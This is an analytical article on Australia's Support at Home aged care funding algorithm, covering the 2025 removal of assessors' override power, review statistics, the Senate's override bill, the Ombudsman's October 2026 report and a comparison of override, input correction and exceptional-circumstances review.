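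Critics reply that averages work poorly for disability because people's circumstances vary so much. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, made this point in support of Chaney's bill. Brennan and colleagues add that simple systems cannot account for unusual cases, and cite reports that the I-CAN tool had not been tested on a wide enough variety of disabilities. They also noticed that every example of automation in the bill's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim, the kind of decision where they think human oversight matters most.

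These arguments are partly compatible. A standard method can set most budgets while staff keep the power to depart from it, if they record their reasons and the agency checks whether they treat similar people alike. This would cost more than allowing no exceptions, but it would show which groups the method serves badly, which repeating the same calculation would not. The government still plans to consult on updated rules for the new plans, so it could add this power before April 2027.

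## Australia's aged care algorithm and the fight over human override, 2025 to 2026

Since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has decided how much home care funding an older Australian receives, and the official who issues the decision cannot replace the result. The new NDIS plans may work in much the same way from 2027. Within months, the aged care system had led to almost a thousand requests for review. The Senate has voted to let assessors override the algorithm, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman has recommended the same. The government has instead let staff correct the answers they enter, and has promised a separate review for exceptional cases.

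### From the visit to the decision

Support at Home is the federal programme that pays for care and practical help for older people living in their own homes. It replaced the Home Care Packages scheme on the day the new Aged Care Act took effect. Every applicant is assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which records information about them and calculates a result.

An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and asks about health, mobility and circumstances. Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24% of assessments were done by phone and that a complex one could last three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor types in the answers, can add free-text notes and, where needed, uses one or more of the IAT's 11 clinically validated tests, which cover areas such as memory and mobility.

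An algorithm then works out the funding level in three steps, according to internal papers the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released under freedom of information law. It considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. The outcome is a Support at Home level, a place in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or no ongoing help at home. A separate algorithm gives people approved for Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. The free-text notes are not used in the calculation, but the assessor draws on them afterwards to write a support plan.

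An official called the assessment delegate has the legal power to approve services and set the level. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure the assessor had filled in the tool properly. In Atkinson's account, the human decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. The delegate therefore checks that description but does not decide what help the person should get.

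The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, which is a fair description of how it runs because it applies the same fixed calculation to everyone. But the third step uses regression equations, formulas whose weights come from a statistical analysis of past cases. Nobody can work out these weights from the legislation, whereas a lawyer could work out Robodebt's averaging rule with a calculator.

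### How assessors lost the override

Earlier versions of the tool left room for human judgement. Development began in 2020, and in 2022 assessors tested it on actors playing older people, with an override available. A three-month pilot that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the pilot data for the department and thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding. It said the option of keeping a human in charge of the final funding decision was an important consideration in its opinion, and it did not examine whether the system was good enough to use without one.

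Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Greg Pugh, who ran the responsible division, would say only that the decision was "made by government". The department had promised assessors an override in early guidance, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Providers and assessors said they learned of the change a few days before the launch, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

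The released emails are consistent with that complaint. On 14 October 2025 an official sent Pugh "dot points on override", marked as high importance, explaining that delegates had to set funding levels by the method in the Aged Care Rules. Staff also prepared an announcement for 31 October, the day before the launch, saying that a new edition of the assessment manual would "clarify" when assessors could override the tool. Assessors could still override it to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

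The department gave a legal reason for not allowing overrides. Section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each level, and the department concluded that a delegate could not approve any level other than the one the tool produced. A script for calls to the organisations that employ assessors cited "clear legal guidance". The department blacked out parts of related emails as legally privileged, so outsiders cannot check all the advice. Even if the advice was correct and assessors had to follow the Rules, the government had written those Rules and could have included an exception.

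The override function stayed in the software because assessors needed it for the permitted cases, but anyone who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from 1 November and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" in doing so. But these organisations held five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to ANAO, so they had good reason to discourage their staff from using the override.

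Officials expected objections and prepared a response to the question of how anyone could trust the result when "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would use their judgement to complete the tool. Assessors still judge whether a person can dress without help, for example, but no longer decide how much help the person's whole situation calls for.

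### The department's case

Pugh told the inquiry that the old system had given people with similar clinical needs very different amounts, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the Home Care Packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent package funds, which the department took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

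The difference between jurisdictions is the better evidence, because differences in age and health are probably too small to explain such a large gap. The unspent money is harder to interpret, since people may also have failed to find a care worker or saved part of their package for when they were frailer. In either case, the department is right that funding is limited and that an assessor who is generous to one client leaves less for people the assessor never meets.

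The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, also defended the new system as faster. In a radio interview in March, he spoke of waits of under one month (HelloCare, 2026). According to ANAO, people outside hospital had waited 53.5 days on average for an assessment in October 2025, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. The ban on overrides is unlikely to have saved much time, because the assessor still has to visit and ask the questions, and choosing a different level at the end would take minutes. A more plausible reason for any improvement is that the same reform merged three separate assessment arrangements into one.

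The need for consistency supports a standard calculation but does not by itself rule out exceptions. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that the algorithm should be a guide that assessors can override when a person's circumstances warrant it. The department could reply that overrides might bring back the old differences if assessors in one state made far more exceptions than those in another. That would depend on how closely someone examined the exceptions, and the department had already planned to monitor them.

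### The assessors' case

People who work with the tool complain that it cannot account for everything an assessor learns during a visit. Lynda Henderson, who helped design it, told Open Forum of her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt because assessors could not override a result they disagreed with. Both systems removed an experienced person's judgement to handle cases uniformly. But Robodebt unlawfully demanded money that people did not owe, whereas the aged care tool rations a benefit under rules prescribed by law.

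John Wilson's case shows what worried assessors. According to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026), he was almost 92 when the system approved him for level 7, one of the highest funding levels. But it gave him a low priority and a ten-month wait, and he died before the care arrived.

The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because a frail man whose family is coping may be able to wait longer than someone with lesser needs who has nobody to help. Nobody can tell from this account whether earlier care would have prolonged his life. But ten months is a long time for a man of that age with such great needs, and an assessor who thought so had no power to move him up the queue.

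The government accepted that the priority algorithm had a problem with at least one illness, motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the body. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. Liao writes that the tool had repeatedly rated these cases as less urgent than they were. The pathway helps everyone with that diagnosis and does not depend on a sympathetic assessor. People deteriorating just as quickly from other diseases still have to wait for the government to notice the same problem with theirs.

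### What the review figures show

An older person who disagrees with a decision, or a registered supporter acting for them, has 28 days to ask for an internal review, according to My Aged Care's *Request for an Internal Review of a Decision Form*. The department then has up to 90 days to complete the review.

Liao counts 989 requests since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. SBS News dates the total of 989 to March, so the number of requests by June may have been higher. The finalised cases ended as follows:

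| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not stated | 65 |
| **Total finalised** | **606** |

Reviewers therefore ruled on the merits in 224 known cases and changed the decision in 132 of them, or 59%. This is not the tool's error rate, because people are more likely to ask for a review when they have a strong case, and some decisions may have changed because an assessor had entered a wrong answer, not because of a fault in the formula. The 215 withdrawals could include people who solved their problem another way as well as people who gave up.

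Politicians on both sides chose figures that suited their case. Rae pointed out in March that more than 180,000 assessments had led to only 800 requests, less than half a per cent. But a low number of requests is weak evidence that decisions are right, particularly when the people affected are frail and have 28 days to act. *Labor's scandalous aged care failings called out*, from the opposition Nationals, compared 5 successful requests out of 678 by 24 February with a success rate of 36% in an earlier period. That made the new system look harsher than it was, because the department had not yet decided most of the 678.

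The share of requests that led to a changed decision rose as the department finalised more of them. When it told the Senate inquiry about roughly 800 requests, it had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 (13%). By June it had finalised 606 and changed the decision in 132 (22%). Requests that fail on a technicality are usually quick to close, which may explain the low early rates.

It is also unclear how much a reviewer could do for someone whose answers were all correct. The Rules set the funding level for those answers, and presumably bind the reviewer as well as the original delegate. If so, most of the successful reviews of funding levels must have succeeded because answers were corrected. The department could not tell the inquiry how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, so it is not known how often staff thought it was wrong.

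### Corrected answers and the Senate's bill

At first, an assessor who had finalised an assessment could not reopen it, even after spotting a mistake. A delegate could ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. From 29 June 2026, delegates could send an assessment back before making the decision, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The assessor then amended the answers, the algorithm ran again, and the delegate saw both the old and new results.

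This is input correction, the power that Arkansas nurses had in effect. Suppose an assessor mistakenly records that Joan, a hypothetical applicant, can shower alone. The delegate notices a conflicting answer and returns the assessment. The corrected version puts Joan on a higher level before she receives a decision, so she avoids a review that could have taken three months.

Now suppose every answer in Joan's assessment is correct. Her husband lifts her out of bed each morning, so the tool counts that need as met. He is 88 and about to have heart surgery, which the assessor has recorded in the free-text notes because no question covers it. The delegate can keep returning the assessment, but the result won't change unless the assessor enters something untrue.

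Some assessors may be tempted to enter false answers to get a higher funding level. Earlier in June the department had begun to show them more about how their answers contributed to the result, and the new screens let delegates compare results before and after a change. Both measures help honest staff find mistakes, but they also make it easier to learn which answers raise the funding level. Some Polish job-centre staff learned to influence their profiling tool in a similar way. If assessors did this, the official record would describe the person falsely and would not show that anyone had disagreed with the algorithm.

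Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround" that added inefficiency and saved the department from admitting there was a problem. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) criticized the change as insufficient in many respects.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm had been used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the result was wrong. Without this right to reassessment, the new override would not help people who had already received their decisions.

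The Senate passed the bill even though the governing Labor Party voted against it. The Greens, One Nation and Pocock supported it, according to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. Rae then promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight over the winter, Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reported on 2 July. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee such oversight. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that the concession had not calmed the anger.

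The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Labor moved to shut down debate and the bill stalled, according to Aged Care Insite. Kate Chaney's broader bill on automated decisions, introduced that September, faces the same obstacle.

The government's alternative was an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match a person's needs. Accounts differ on whether the pathway lets staff override the algorithm. The Nationals quoted the government as saying that decisions could change in "extenuating circumstances", which sounds like a limited override. According to Liao, staff can only change the answers, and the algorithm still sets the funding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge aged care decisions, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted clearer rules on appeals and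 a role for independent advocates.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

The Ombudsman had announced an investigation in April. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight essential to protecting older people. The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

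The central concern was that assessors could not change a result even when they considered it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman agreed with the department that the current law gives assessors no authority to change results. It therefore recommended changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

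Terry Carney had worried about this kind of case, in which a lawful scheme may still do harm. The Ombudsman went further than in the 2017 Robodebt report by criticising a design that Parliament and the government had authorised, but could still only make recommendations.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with either of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, 17.1 (review and transparency) and 17.2 (an audit body). The finding on 17.1 is more damaging for the department because it could have explained its own tool at any time. The Royal Commission had addressed 17.2 to the government as a whole, and a single department could not have set up a national auditor.

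The released emails show that officials had discussed Recommendation 17.1 less than two weeks before the launch. On 19 October 2025 one official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but acknowledged in the same email that the Rules set out the first two steps and not the equations for the third. The Ombudsman later said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. Both descriptions make sense, because the formula is simple enough for experts to check but they need the equations to do so.

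The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the launch and less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. If they can, an advocate could show that a particular answer lowered someone's funding level. That would strengthen a request for correction, but it would not give anyone the power to depart from the formula.

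The Ombudsman objected that nobody could correct the algorithm's result when it was wrong. Even an accurate formula will occasionally produce a wrong result, so the recommendation does not depend on a high error rate. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one.

### The dispute over testing

In reply, the department cited the 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to the Nationals, officials had confirmed at a Senate hearing that the algorithm now in use had not been trialled live before the launch.

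These statements are compatible because they are about different things. The 2023 pilot could show whether assessors could collect the information, though the evidence was uneven because Taylor Fry found that assessors had seldom used the memory tests in the first half. The 2024–25 assessments gave the department a lot of data for adjusting the formula and came closer to the trial period Taylor Fry had recommended. Neither could show what would happen when the final formula set the funding and staff had to accept it. To find out, the department could have asked assessors to record the level they would have chosen, compared it with the algorithm's, and examined the largest differences before launch.

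The department "noted" the recommendation for an override, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

In November, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors could override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee went further than the Ombudsman and concluded that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care. Yesil also reports that older people were ending up in hospital before they received support at home. That is plausible, but a shortage of funded places also causes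 delays, and a better formula would only change who waits. The government released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 for the following year, according to Aged Care Insite.

### Three remedies compared

Override, input correction and exceptional-circumstances review would each put a person back into the process, but they differ most in what that person could change and for whom.

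| What a reviewer needs | Override | Input correction | Exceptional-circumstances review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to replace the result | Yes | No | Unclear, and only for some cases |
| Access to the reasons | Needs the full formula and the assessor's notes | Shows results before and after a change | Depends on what assessors send |
| Time and competence | Assessor has met the person; delegate relies on the file | Same staff, with extra work | A specialist team could have more time |
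| No penalty for disagreeing | At risk if contracts discourage overrides | Safer, because staff only correct facts | Depends on who may refer a case |
| Action before the harm | Yes, if used before the decision | Yes, since June 2026 | Depends on when the review takes place |

Input correction works well for mistakes, and it is the only one of the three already in use. It would have helped John Wilson only if one of the answers that led to his low priority was wrong. An override like the one the Ombudsman recommends could have helped him even if every answer was right, as long as it covered priority as well as funding.

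The review planned for January would suit people with a rare disease or a very unusual combination of needs. Joan might not qualify, because it is not exceptional for an 88-year-old husband to need surgery. Many of the people wrongly assessed by a formula will have ordinary problems that the questions don't cover. A narrow test for review would exclude them, but a generous one could produce more cases than the reviewers can handle. With 180,000 assessments in less than five months, referring just 2% would produce about 3,600 cases, more than four times the number of review requests in that period.

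An override also carries the greatest risk of bringing back the inconsistency that the department wanted to end. Ruston's bill would give the power to assessors, who have usually spoken to the applicant. The Ombudsman would give it to delegates, who know less about the person but see the work of several assessors and may find it easier to treat similar cases alike. Under either version, the department would have good cause to ask for written reasons and to compare override rates between regions. It would need to keep these checks separate from contract management, because an assessment organisation that feared losing its contract if its override rate rose would soon teach its staff to accept the algorithm's result.
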